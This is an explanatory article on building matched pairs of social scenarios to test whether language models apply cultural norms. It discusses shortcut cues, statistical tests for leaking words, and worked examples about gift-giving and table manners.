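# Paired scenarios for testing whether language models apply cultural norms

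## What a paired cultural scenario tests

A paired cultural scenario consists of two short descriptions of a social situation that share nearly all their words but differ in one detail. That detail determines whether someone has behaved properly by the standards of a particular community. Researchers use these pairs to test whether a language model applies a social rule or only reacts to the surrounding wording.

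Present-giving in China makes a convenient example. Scroope and Evason, in *Chinese Culture*, a page of the Australian reference work Cultural Atlas, explain that people there do not open a gift straight away or in front of the giver. A test writer could turn this into two stories:

> Mei visits her colleague Jun at his home in Chengdu and hands him a wrapped present. Jun thanks her, puts it aside and pours the tea. Is what Jun did acceptable?

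> Mei visits her colleague Jun at his home in Chengdu and hands him a wrapped present. Jun thanks her, opens it and pours the tea. Is what Jun did acceptable?

By the custom, the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no.

Suppose a model sees only the first story and answers yes. That is weak evidence. The model may have used the custom. It may also have picked up on the thanks and the tea, which sound like good manners anywhere, or it may lean towards approving of whatever it reads. (The lean is real: Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, found that models did better on stories in which the characters kept the norm.)

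The second story separates these explanations. The thanks and the tea appear in both versions, so a rule that uses only the shared words must give both versions the same verdict. Since the correct verdicts differ, that rule gets exactly one wrong. The main advantage of pairing is that the test writer does not need to list every cue a model might rely on, because the same reasoning applies to shared cues that nobody has thought of.

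A paired scenario does not control for the words that change between its two stories. A model that treated "opens it" as greedy and "puts it aside" as restrained would get both stories right without knowing anything about China. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in a test of everyday knowledge by pairing two contexts with two target sentences, so that each target fits only one context. In one of its templates, a person is either polite or rude to somebody, and the target sentence has that person either respecting or insulting them. A general preference for the "respecting" sentence doesn't help a model, because that sentence is correct in only one of the two contexts.

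For the gift example, the equivalent would be to run both stories again in a country where hosts usually open gifts at once. Customs do differ between countries. Western University's *Gift Giving*, a guide for people who receive foreign visitors, warns readers not to expect a visitor to open a gift in front of them. But norms seldom reverse as cleanly as spatial concepts like left and right. Where guests expect to see a gift opened, a host who puts it aside may seem a little cool, but few guests would call that unacceptable.

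### The basic terms

A cultural norm is a shared expectation in a community about how to behave in a given kind of situation. Many norms apply only to some people. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which recalls funeral rites in China but should not be held against diners outside that tradition. Norms also depend on the situation, since the same act can be acceptable at a party and offensive at a funeral. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) therefore places each of fifteen behaviours in ten situations, giving 150 scenarios.

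Norms also change over time. Scroope and Evason record that guests in China traditionally left a little food on the plate to show that the host had provided enough, but that campaigns against waste now encourage people to finish everything. A test item that marks a clean plate as rude may therefore be outdated.

A scenario is a short description of a social situation that a model must judge or respond to. A surface cue is a feature of the scenario's text, such as its length, a particular word or a country's name, that a model can use to predict the right answer without applying the cultural norm. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on surface cues and works on a flawed test but not on the real task.

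*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from well beyond language. Image classifiers recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach, because they use the grass as a cue. Rats in a maze seemed to tell colours apart remarkably well for animals with such poor colour vision, until researchers found that they were smelling the paint. The rats are the closer parallel to a cultural benchmark, because they passed the original test and only controlling for smell showed what they had been responding to. If every rude character in a benchmark also raises their voice, a model could pass by responding to the raised voice instead of applying the cultural norm.

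Two kinds of pair help to detect shortcuts. A minimal pair has two scenarios that differ only in the detail that changes the correct answer, as with Jun's two stories. An invariance pair has two scenarios that differ in a detail that should not change the answer, such as Jun's name. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought a version of this distinction into language technology from software testing. Its tests alter an input and check that the output stays the same or changes in the expected direction, depending on whether the alteration should matter. Swapping place names in customers' messages to airlines, such as Cuba and Canada, should not affect how a tool classifies the customer's mood, but Google's commercial tool for this task failed 20.8% of these tests.

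In a cultural test the country often matters, so the same edit can belong to either kind of pair, depending on the norm. Small props can also introduce a norm by accident. Scroope and Evason note that white, blue or black wrapping has unhappy associations in China, and that clocks and umbrellas are taboo as gifts. A writer who changes the wrapping paper from red to white, intending only to vary an incidental detail, adds a second norm to the story, so the two versions are no longer an invariance pair.

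### Two meanings of "positive" and "negative"

Benchmark designers label their scenarios positive and negative, and they use the words in two ways.

In a judgment test, the model reads about a character's conduct and judges it. The character follows the norm in the positive scenario and breaks it in the negative scenario. Jun's stories are of this type, and the norm applies in both.

In a role-play test, the model plays a character and must decide how to act. No one in the scenario has followed or broken the norm yet, so the labels describe the situation. A scenario is positive if the norm calls for the behaviour being tested and negative if that behaviour would be out of place. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in this way. An employee should at first decline the boss's offer of coffee, but a chief executive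 who declines an employee's special tea may seem disrespectful.

The gift example also works as role-play, with the model playing Jun. In the positive scenario, Mei hands Jun a gift, and the model should leave it unopened. In the negative scenario, she hands over a sealed parcel containing a spare part that Jun ordered and asks whether it is the right one, so the model should open it.

More than labelling is at stake. The judgment pair tests conformity, meaning whether an action follows a norm that does apply. The role-play pair also tests applicability, meaning whether the norm bears on the situation at all. A model that has the gift rule and extends it to everything in wrapping will pass the first and fail the second. Two benchmarks that both report 90% on negative scenarios may therefore have measured different abilities. (Judgment tests can include applicability as well; Rao and colleagues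 do so with a third label for stories that neither follow nor break the norm.)

### Knowing a norm, seeing that it applies, acting on it

To answer correctly about Jun, the model may need to have learned the custom and to recognize that it applies to this parcel in a Chengdu flat, although the story mentions neither China nor any custom. It may then also need to base its answer on the custom. A failure at any of these three steps can produce the same wrong output.

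Direct questions test only the first. Rao and colleagues cite a typical one: "Is it okay to eat with your left hand in India?" The question supplies the act and the country, and asking it suggests that the combination is a problem. A model could answer it by remembering one sentence from a travel guide. In a scenario, the left hand would be one detail among several, and the model would have to identify it as the relevant one. The difference is one of degree, though. A scenario that only retells the guidebook sentence with names added requires little more than recall, and Jun's second story comes close to that.

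There is good evidence that language models often fail to use cultural knowledge they have. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations that hint at the user's country, for instance by mentioning a thermometer bought at Fnac.com, a French shop. The user then asks about a picture, and a good answer needs that country's unit, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Units are conventions rather than norms of conduct, but they have the advantage that a country's standard is rarely in dispute. After one hint, the best model of each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two hints almost always. They chose the right unit much less often. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models nearly closed the gap.

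*CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models know a norm separately from whether they apply it. To test knowledge, it pairs a statement of each norm with its negation. A model counts as knowing the norm only if it calls the statement true and the negation false, which catches models that agree with everything. In one scenario format, models had to pick the one acceptable option out of four, and all fourteen configurations of leading models, the newest from 2026, scored above 90%. In another, they had to judge each option alone and get all four right, and their scores fell to between 25% and 53%.

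Part of that fall is arithmetic. Random guessing scores 25% in the first format and about 6% in the second, and a model that judged single options correctly 85% of the time would get all four right only about 52% of the time if its errors were independent. GPT-5.2's results are more telling than the fall. It had the highest accuracy of the leading models on the harder format but the lowest coverage of the underlying norms, which suggests that applying a norm takes more than knowing it.

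Researchers who look inside a model for cultural knowledge need the same caution because, as *The Culture Within* (2026) points out, a model may encode a norm without relying on it. A failed pair also doesn't show by itself where the failure lies. The direct question is still useful here, because if a model answers it correctly and still misjudges Jun, the model knew the custom and went wrong at a later step.

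### Where the design comes from

The minimal pair began in the study of speech sounds. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and mean different things, so the two vowels must be distinct units in English.

Computer scientists developed similar pairs using pronouns. In a 1972 thesis, Terry Winograd imagined city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". Changing the verb changes who "they" are, and no rule of grammar explains why. Hector Levesque later proposed collecting such pairs as a test of machine understanding. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, contains the best-known example, in which a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big or too small.

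Levesque and colleagues already knew that the changed word could make a pair useless as a test. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only the women could be pregnant and only the pills could be carcinogenic, so a program could work out what "they" referred to without using the rest of the sentence.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount that no system did much better than chance at the 2016 competition, but that by November 2019 one had reached 90.1% on the standard set. Several of them had helped create the challenge, and they concluded that solving these schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. Pairing the sentences controlled for the text they shared, but it could not guarantee that systems used commonsense reasoning to reach the right answers.

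Kocijan and colleagues also mention a schema that depends on one man's ingratitude after another has paid for his college education, and remark that it might not work as well where college is nearly free. Cultural tests consist of cases like this, which would be defects in a test of common sense.

Linguists have used pairs of sentences to study grammar in language models. For *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The comparison is fair only if the two sentences match in length and vocabulary, because both affect probability regardless of grammar.

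Tests of social rules have used contrasting cases more readily than strictly matched ones. Rao and colleagues had a model write separate stories for each label, so their acceptable and unacceptable stories are not edits of one another. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses strict matching. Each of its moral and norm items is a short phrase with a better and a worse version. The two versions differ by one to three tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads) and have the same number of tokens as each other for each of the 14 models in the study. The researchers wrote all the new pairs before running any of those models on them.

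## How wording gives away the answer and what matching removes

When a test writer composes the acceptable and unacceptable stories separately, the stories usually differ in more than the conduct they describe. The acceptable one may have a warmer tone or a happier ending, and a model can then reach the right verdict from either cue. The table shows the story of Jun with one such cue added at a time. By Chinese custom, Jun should put Mei's present aside unopened.

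| Cue | Jun keeps the norm | Jun breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Adverb | Jun politely puts the present aside. | Jun greedily opens the present. |
| Negation | Jun waits until Mei has left. | Jun does not wait until Mei has left. |
| Apology | Jun puts the present aside and pours the tea. | Jun opens the present, says sorry and pours the tea. |
| Bystander's reaction | Mei smiles. | Mei looks at the floor. |
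| Length | Jun puts it aside. | Jun opens it at once, pulling off the ribbon and holding the contents up to the light. |
| "Traditional" | Jun pours the traditional tea. | Jun pours the tea. |

### How much the cues give away

Describing a bystander's reaction can give away the answer almost completely. For *Moral Stories*, a collection of 12,000 short narratives, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write a norm-keeping action, a norm-breaking action and a consequence of each. A classifier given only the action labelled 79% to 84% of actions correctly, depending on how the researchers divided the stories between training and testing. Adding the consequence raised its accuracy to 98% to 99%. The workers tended to give good actions happy outcomes and bad actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could rely on the tone of the consequence. In one story, a man eats an Indian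 takeaway at his desk and the smell annoys his co-workers. Their annoyance reveals the writer's verdict even to a reader with no opinion about eating curry in offices.

Negation and length look more innocent. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test in which a model must prefer a true answer to a common falsehood. They reduced each answer to six numbers, including its count of negating words, its rate of hedging words and its length. A simple classifier that saw these numbers and never saw the question told true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Without the negation count it managed 62.5%. In HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot invented answers, the invented ones average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. (Length is at least easy to control. The two kinds of action in *Moral Stories*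 average 15.1 and 15.0 tokens.)

Words such as "traditional" give away the answer less directly. Linguists call a category marked when speakers signal it explicitly but leave the default category unmentioned. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies this idea to cultures, and *CULTURE-GEN* (2024) counted such markers in text that models wrote about food, clothing and similar topics. Markers were rare when the prompt named no culture and much more common when it named one. So a model may well write "the traditional tea" in a story set in Chengdu but just "tea" in a story with no stated setting. The word gives away the answer if it appears mostly in scenarios where somebody keeps the custom, which is likely when the writer uses it to hint that a custom applies. In a role-play test, it could reveal which scenarios the norm applies to.

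### Why writers put them in

The writer knows before writing a story whether the behavior in it should be judged acceptable. Someone who has to write about an unacceptable visit will think of a rude guest and describe the guest in words that suggest rudeness.

Instructions to writers only partly prevent this. Emelin and colleagues told their workers to avoid morally charged words in the actions and not to create the bad action by simply negating the good one, but still found 100 words that were clearly associated with one label. The classifier that saw only the action scored 79% on test stories whose actions contained none of these words, compared with 84% on test stories chosen for their unusual norms. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from actions that are wrong under almost any norm, such as cutting a hole in a neighbour's fence, rather than from leakage.

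Language models seem to write test items whose wording gives away the answer even more than that of human-written items. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) rebuilt SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave three models the instructions that crowd workers had received. A classifier that sees only the second sentence should be right little more than a third of the time. It was right for 72% of the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% of the models' sentences.

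Part of the reason is repetition. GPT-4 often contradicted a sentence by having people swim, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the data it generated. Another part is probably copying from the prompt. "Someone" and "catch" both appeared in the prompt's example of a neutral sentence, and both gave away that label in the data from Llama, one of the other two models. A designer whose prompt illustrates rudeness with a guest who interrupts should expect many of the generated scenarios to involve interrupting.

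Model-written sentences also seem to share the patterns of human-written ones. When Proebsting and Poliak trained a classifier on the human-written sentences, it did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones (72%). Switching from one model to another would not remove the problem either, since classifiers trained on one model's sentences also worked well on the others'.

### Why no single word should predict the verdict

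Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned these observations into a theory. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the text, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means that

p(label | word) = 1/2 for every word.

In real film reviews, the word "amazing" tends to go with praise, and a company sorting reviews should use that fact. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also be sarcastic or negated, and reads the rest of the review before deciding. A test of that competence has to remove the correlation between the word and praise, even though the correlation is real.

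The same reasoning applies to "politely". Polite people probably keep norms more often than rude people, but someone who knows the Chinese custom can tell that Jun has broken it even if he opens the present politely.

I is possible to ask too much here.

An apology usually follows a breach, and a scenario in which people apologize for good manners would be odd. Namjoo and colleagues make a similar concession about negation in TruthfulQA, where the questions concern popular misconceptions and a true answer often naturally starts with "no". A word that predicts the label is therefore a reason to reread the scenarios that contain it, though the designer will sometimes decide to keep it.

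#### How a writer's taste becomes a bias

Gardner and colleagues model the writer as someone who rejects mismatches. Suppose that "politely" comes to mind equally often in norm-keeping and norm-breaking scenarios. Whenever it comes up alongside a broken norm, the writer feels that something is off and, with probability r, drops the idea and thinks of another. All of the norm-keeping half survives, together with a fraction 1 − r of the norm-breaking half. Among the finished scenarios that contain the word, the norm-keeping share is

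p(norm kept | "politely") = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

Replacement ideas pass through the same filter, so they don't change this ratio. If the writer never rejects anything (r = 0), the share is 1/2, and if the writer always rejects polite offenders (r = 1), it is 1. Gardner and colleagues offer this only as a rough model of what writers produce, not as an account of their psychology.

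If "politely" occurs in 40 finished scenarios and 30 of them are norm-keeping, the norm-keeping share is 0.75. Solving 0.75 = 1/(2 − r) gives r ≈ 0.67, which means the writer thought of about 30 norm-breaking scenarios containing "politely" and dropped 20 of them.

More scenarios from the same writer won't reduce this bias. The observed share varies around 1/(2 − r) with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is that expected share and n is the number of scenarios containing the word. The standard deviation is about 7 percentage points at 40 scenarios and less than one at 4,000, so adding scenarios brings the share closer to 75% rather than the 50% the designer wanted. More writers help if their tastes differ, because their biases then tend to cancel. The biases probably won't cancel for "politely", since most people would think the word sounds slightly wrong when it describes an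 offender.

#### Testing a word

To check whether a share of 0.75 could be luck, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here p̂ is the observed share and p₀ is the share expected without bias. For "politely", z = 0.25 / √(0.25/40) ≈ 3.2. Chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in a thousand tries.

However, a designer who tests 1,000 words should expect about one result like this by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of words tested. With 1,000 words and an overall error rate of 1%, z must exceed about 4.3, so the test would not flag "politely". At the same 75% share, the word would need to occur in about 73 scenarios to be flagged. Small cultural benchmarks can therefore pass this test while containing strong cues.

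Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, applied the test to a benchmark of everyday knowledge in which about a fifth of the items are plausible. They set p₀ to each label's actual share of the data instead of 1/2, and ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

### What matching removes and what it leaves

The two versions of a minimal pair share most of their words, so the writer cannot choose those words separately for each verdict. If "politely" is in the shared text, it appears in both the norm-keeping and the norm-breaking version. Across complete pairs, exactly half of its appearances in shared text are therefore in norm-breaking scenarios, even if the writer tends to associate politeness with keeping norms. The same holds for every other unedited word and for any combination of unedited words.

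The edited words can still give away the answer, as when a writer changes "politely" to "rudely". So can a repeated phrase. If "puts it aside" is the right conduct in every pair that uses the phrase, a model can answer correctly by learning the phrase, without applying the custom.

Matching can also keep the z-test from detecting a word that gives away the answer. Suppose "politely" appears in the shared text of 100 pairs, and in 10 other pairs it appears only in the norm-keeping version. It then occurs 210 times, 110 of them in norm-keeping versions, and z is only 0.7. If we count only the 10 pairs in which the edit added or removed the word, all 10 occurrences are in norm-keeping versions and z is 3.2. For a matched set, it makes sense to test the edited words separately.

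#### When edits remove a bias

Gardner and colleagues also asked when editing an already biased collection cures it. Their answer depends on the writer's rejection rate r and on two properties of the edits. The sensitivity s is how often the edit changes the verdict, among edited texts that contain the word. The quantity e is how often the edit itself put the word there. If all of these are independent across words, the share of norm-keeping scenarios among the edited texts that contain the word is

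p = (1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r).

This equals 1/2 only if r = 0, s = 1/2 or e = 1. If r = 0, there was no bias to remove. Reaching e = 1 would require the editor to insert every word into every text that lacks it, which is infeasible for language. The remaining option is s = 1/2, which means that about half of the edits should change the verdict and half should leave it unchanged.

This is consistent with the case for minimal pairs, where every edit changes the verdict, because complete pairs include both the originals and the edits. Of the 40 scenarios with "politely", 30 are norm-keeping. If a designer edits something else in each so that the verdict flips, the edited versions contain 10 norm-keeping scenarios and 30 norm-breaking ones. Originals and edits together contain 40 of each, so the complete set is balanced. But a designer who trains a model on the originals and tests it on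 the edits only reverses the cue.

If a randomly chosen half of the edits flip the verdict, the edited versions contain 20 norm-keeping and 20 norm-breaking scenarios. But the originals and edited versions together contain 50 norm-keeping scenarios and only 30 norm-breaking ones. So a test that uses whole pairs needs minimal pairs to balance the verdicts, while a test that uses only edited texts needs a mixture of minimal pairs and invariance pairs.

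Two existing datasets fit the prediction for edited texts. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost all the words in the edited questions fell within the range expected without bias. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the verdict, and the edited reviews contained as many give-away words as the originals. Presumably the editors had to replace the words of praise and blame, which are themselves the give-away words.

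Gardner and colleagues warn that human edits never fully meet the independence assumptions. An editor who adds "politely" whenever the new verdict is favourable clearly violates them. They treat the result as a guideline under which editors vary whether the verdict changes, keep that choice unrelated to which words they change, and check the words afterwards.

### Looking for leaks in a finished set

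The z-test examines one word at a time, but a bag-of-words classifier can combine many weak cues. Ignoring word order, it learns from some scenarios which words go with which verdict, then labels the rest. Proebsting and Poliak found that ten words were enough to classify more than 60% of the model-written sentences correctly. On the human-written sentences, ten words gave barely better accuracy than always guessing the most common label.

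Both versions of a pair must go in the training set or both in the test set, as Namjoo and colleagues did with their pairs of answers. Otherwise the classifier learns that a story about Mei, Chengdu and tea is acceptable, and is then tested on a near-copy with the opposite verdict. That can push its score below chance and hide a real leak.

If the classifier finds a leak, deleting the most revealing words may not fix it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a collection of real and fake news articles. After the researchers removed duplicates and the tags that named a source, a simple classifier did almost as well as before, because the two groups of articles differed in style throughout. A set of cultural scenarios would have the same problem if all the norm-keeping stories sounded like an etiquette guide.

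Namjoo and colleagues instead removed whole pairs, starting with those that contributed most to the leak. This cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the accuracy of their six-number classifier from 68.9% to 52.2%. Few cultural benchmarks could lose two fifths of their items and still be useful.

#### Hiding part of the scenario

Other tests remove a part of the item that a model should need and check whether it can still answer correctly. The meaning of a high score depends on which part is removed.

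- **The action.** In a minimal pair whose only edit is the action, any consistent rule then scores exactly 50%. A different score means that something else varies, such as a reaction that the writer forgot to match.
- **The norm.** This test suits benchmarks that state the rule. In *Moral Stories*, adding the norm to the action raised accuracy from 79–84% to 87–92%, so the classifier could often manage without it. Where a benchmark expects the model to know the norm already, success without a stated rule is the intended result.
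- **The country.** If accuracy hardly changes, the verdict may hold almost everywhere, or the wording may leak it. The story may also still reveal the country, as names like Mei, Jun and Chengdu do. (Hiding the country can also be part of the task: Liang and colleagues withhold it when a model must say whether a norm is universal, so that geography cannot prompt the answer.)

The CultureLens benchmark, which a later section covers, reports no-evidence scores for a similar purpose.

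A low score on such a test gives only limited reassurance. Namjoo and colleagues note that their test can rule out leaks through only six features of the answer, and that some cues work only in combination with the hidden part. Their word lists are in English, so a benchmark in Persian or Chinese would need its own.

A high score shows that a cue is available, but not that a particular model uses it. Models trained on leaky data do seem to learn the cues. Gardner and colleagues gave isolated words to a model trained on SNLI. Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly linked words did. Namjoo and colleagues wrote new questions on which the cues pointed to the false answer. A classifier built on a small Llama model and trained on all of TruthfulQA got 27% of these right, and the same classifier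 trained on the cleaned set got 45%.

Most language models tested on a cultural benchmark have not trained on it, or at least should not have, so they cannot have learned accidental patterns in it, such as one writer's rude guests always wearing hats. But their other training has already taught them that "greedily" is a criticism. For these models, the most worrying cues are therefore those that give away the answer through their ordinary meaning, like the adverbs and the bystander's frown.

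### The word "morally" and the size of an edit

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, the November 2026 study of closely matched phrases, shows how cue words and large edits can affect a conclusion. To find the parts of a model that handle morality, researchers often use prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and see which parts respond. A part that responds might be sensitive to moral content, to judgments by any kind of norm, or just to the word "morally".

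To separate these possibilities, the study used 227 pairs that five annotators had checked without knowing the intended categories. Some pairs contrast conduct judged by a moral standard, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others contrast conduct judged by etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. A third group describes good and bad things with no conduct to judge, such as a harvest after rain or after drought. Every phrase appeared with and without the word "morally".

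Many of the apparently moral patterns inside the models depended on the word "morally". The study examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal activity. Features that an earlier search had identified as moral were 70% to 99% as active on phrases like the one about the harvest as on moral phrases when both ended in "is morally". Removing the word cut their activity on moral phrases to between 1% and 33% of its former level.

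Both versions of a pair contain "morally", so the word cannot reveal which version is better, but it still distorted comparisons between kinds of pair. With the word present, the median gap across 14 models between scores for the better and worse versions was 1.00 on moral pairs, 0.69 on pairs about other norms and 0.37 on purely descriptive pairs. Without it, the gaps were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. Most of the moral pairs' advantage therefore came from a word that appeared in both versions. A benchmark that uses "traditional" in its Chinese pairs but not in its American ones could distort score comparisons between the two countries in the same way.

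The size of the edits also mattered. The two versions in each of the 227 pairs differed by at most three tokens. In an older set that the researchers had used to locate the features, the moral pairs differed by 4.2 tokens on average, and 189 added pairs about other norms differed by 7.7. In 81% of those added pairs, the two versions began with different words.

The comparison pairs had larger edits, which tend to produce larger changes inside a model. Some features still changed more on the moral pairs, so the researchers could safely conclude that such features exist. But they could not use the number of these features to estimate how much of a model's processing is specifically moral. They used the smaller, equal-sized edits to make a fairer comparison of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The heads that the search had identified as moral contributed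 equally to moral judgments and to judgments by other norms when the word "morally" was present, and slightly less to moral judgments when it was absent.

Even when an edit is small, the edited word can give away the answer. "Comforting" and "mocking" already imply approval and disapproval, so a model could rank that pair by its first word alone. The researchers accept that their main pairs do not separate the standard from the topic and wording, so they wrote further pairs. In 73 of these, the edited word is neutral by itself, such as "with" or "without". In a cultural test, changing "right hand" to "left hand" at a meal in India comes close to this, because neither phrase sounds rude to a reader who doesn't know the custom.

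## Building a matched set of scenarios step by step

Leak tests catch faults in a finished set, but designers introduce those faults earlier, when they choose a norm and decide what to vary. A good worked example is whether a dinner guest should finish all the food on the plate. Polite guests finish everything in some countries and leave a little in others, so changing the country where the dinner takes place can reverse the right answer.

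### Finding a norm and stating its limits

Scroope's *Egyptian Culture*, another Cultural Atlas page, advises guests in Egypt to leave a small amount of food as a compliment to the host for providing so well. Evason's *German Culture* advises guests in Germany to eat everything, because this shows that they enjoyed the meal and had enough, and because leaving food is wasteful.

Both pages come from the same publisher, so each norm needs a second source. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The clean-plate club loosens its belt*, a journalist who learned the custom in Egypt recalls that hosts took a clean plate as a sign that they had served too little, and responded with second and third helpings. The German broadcaster DW notes that leftovers may suggest the diner didn't enjoy the meal. Neither source is ideal, since the first is a personal memory and the second concerns restaurants.

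Reference works often put several norms in one description. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark of paired pictures from 7,463 norms, most of them from Rao and colleagues' NormAd. *NormViz* splits descriptions that cover several behaviours, so advice against giving knives or scissors becomes one norm about knives and another about scissors.

The designer then records where and when the norm holds. Cultural Atlas' *Ethiopian Culture* describes leaving a little food as polite in northern Ethiopia but warns that other regions may differ. A story testing this norm therefore needs a setting such as the northern city of Mekelle, because "in Ethiopia" alone leaves the right answer unclear. The occasion can matter too. In China, according to Islands' travel article *The Unexpected Reason To Avoid Joining The Clean Plate Club*, guests in a home should leave some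 food, but diners paying for a restaurant meal should finish it.

The record should also include related norms. Scroope also says that taking a second helping is a compliment in Egypt. A guest who leaves some rice and turns down more would follow one norm but miss a chance to follow another, so the story would have no clear answer.

### Writing the base scenario

The base scenario contains everything that the versions will share. For the plate, it could read:

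> Sam has dinner at a colleague's home in Cairo. At the end of the meal, Sam leaves some rice on the plate. By local custom, would the host take this as a compliment?

The colleague has no name because an Egyptian name would have to change along with the city. The host doesn't react, for the reasons given earlier. The story also shouldn't state the custom if the test is meant to find out whether the model knows it. A sentence about how much the host worries that guests go hungry would come close to doing so. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) screened its scenarios for this kind of disclosure.

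*Moral Stories*, by Emelin and colleagues, offers a useful template. Each story has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, and two actions with a consequence each. Both actions had to be plausible ways of achieving the intention. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on a leash for an hour or lets her off the leash to run around. Both would tire her out, so a model can't find the action that breaks the norm by looking for one that makes no sense.

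#### Whether to name the country

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that test questions should not name the country. They wrote fifteen guidelines for writing questions about Portuguese culture, most with an example that complies and one that doesn't. Many of the bad examples are questions their own writers had proposed.

Under the guidelines, a question should be short and factual, with a single correct answer that doesn't depend on further context. To capture an insider's view, the answer should be something that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know, and it should rest on information at least three years old. To separate models that fit the culture from models that don't, writers should phrase the question as in casual conversation, without mentioning Portugal, and choose one that people from other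 Portuguese-speaking countries would answer differently and that, ideally, ChatGPT would get wrong.

Nine students wrote candidate questions under these rules, and 327 remained after a separate team checked them. For comparison, the researchers built 232 questions using the method of BLEnD, an older benchmark that reuses the same questions for many countries. They then ran seven models on both sets, with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. Gervásio is a version of Llama with extra training for Portuguese.

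| Model | New questions | New questions, told to assume Portugal | BLEnD-style questions | BLEnD-style questions, told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Gervásio beat the Llama model it came from by 14 points on the new questions, but by less than 2 points on the BLEnD-style set. Branco and colleagues conclude that their guidelines produce a test that better distinguishes between models, and that naming the culture inflates scores.

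The 14-point gap seems to come mostly from Gervásio's tendency to treat questions in Portuguese as questions about Portugal, rather than from greater knowledge of the country, because Llama did slightly better than Gervásio once the prompt mentioned Portuguese culture. The advantage was also much smaller for the 8B versions of the two models, at 1.5 points against 1.3. In addition, a rule that favours questions ChatGPT gets wrong will lower scores whatever the questions are about.

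Whether to name the country depends on what the designer wants to measure. To test whether a model knows Egyptian table manners, the designer should specify that Sam is in Cairo. Leaving out the country tests which country the model assumes, which matters for real users but is separate from knowing the manners.

Several of the other guidelines also apply to scenarios, especially the one about what anyone raised in the culture would know. Branco and colleagues' rules against yes/no questions and context-dependent answers don't apply, because pairing reduces the credit a model can get from a lucky guess and a scenario test uses context deliberately.

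### Choosing the detail to change

A designer can change what somebody does, the circumstances in which they do it, or the country. (*The Culture Within* also varies whether the prompt states a norm.)

| Edit | Example | What the pair tests | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Sam leaves some rice or finishes it. | Whether the model can tell which action follows the norm | The edited words may sound polite or rude in themselves. |
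| Circumstance | Sam leaves some rice in a Chinese home or after paying for a restaurant meal in China. | Whether the model knows when the norm holds | The new circumstance may bring in another norm. |
| Country | Sam leaves some rice in Cairo or in Berlin. | Whether the model links the norm to the right community | The scene may not make sense in both countries. |

#### Changing the action

*Moral Stories* shows how much wording can matter even when both actions serve the same purpose. Emelin and colleagues tested the classifier described earlier, which they built on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, by dividing the stories into training and test sets in three ways. One test set contained the most unusual norms, another the stories whose actions had none of the 100 most revealing words, and the third the stories with the most similar pairs of actions.

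| What the classifier saw | Unusual norms | No revealing words | Most similar actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |

Controlling for revealing words lowered the classifier's score by 5 points when its input was only the action, but by 1 point when the input also included the norm, situation and intention. This suggests that the classifier relied less on revealing words when it had more useful information. The set with similar actions was about as hard as the set without revealing words, so the researchers concluded that word frequency was one of the main cues.

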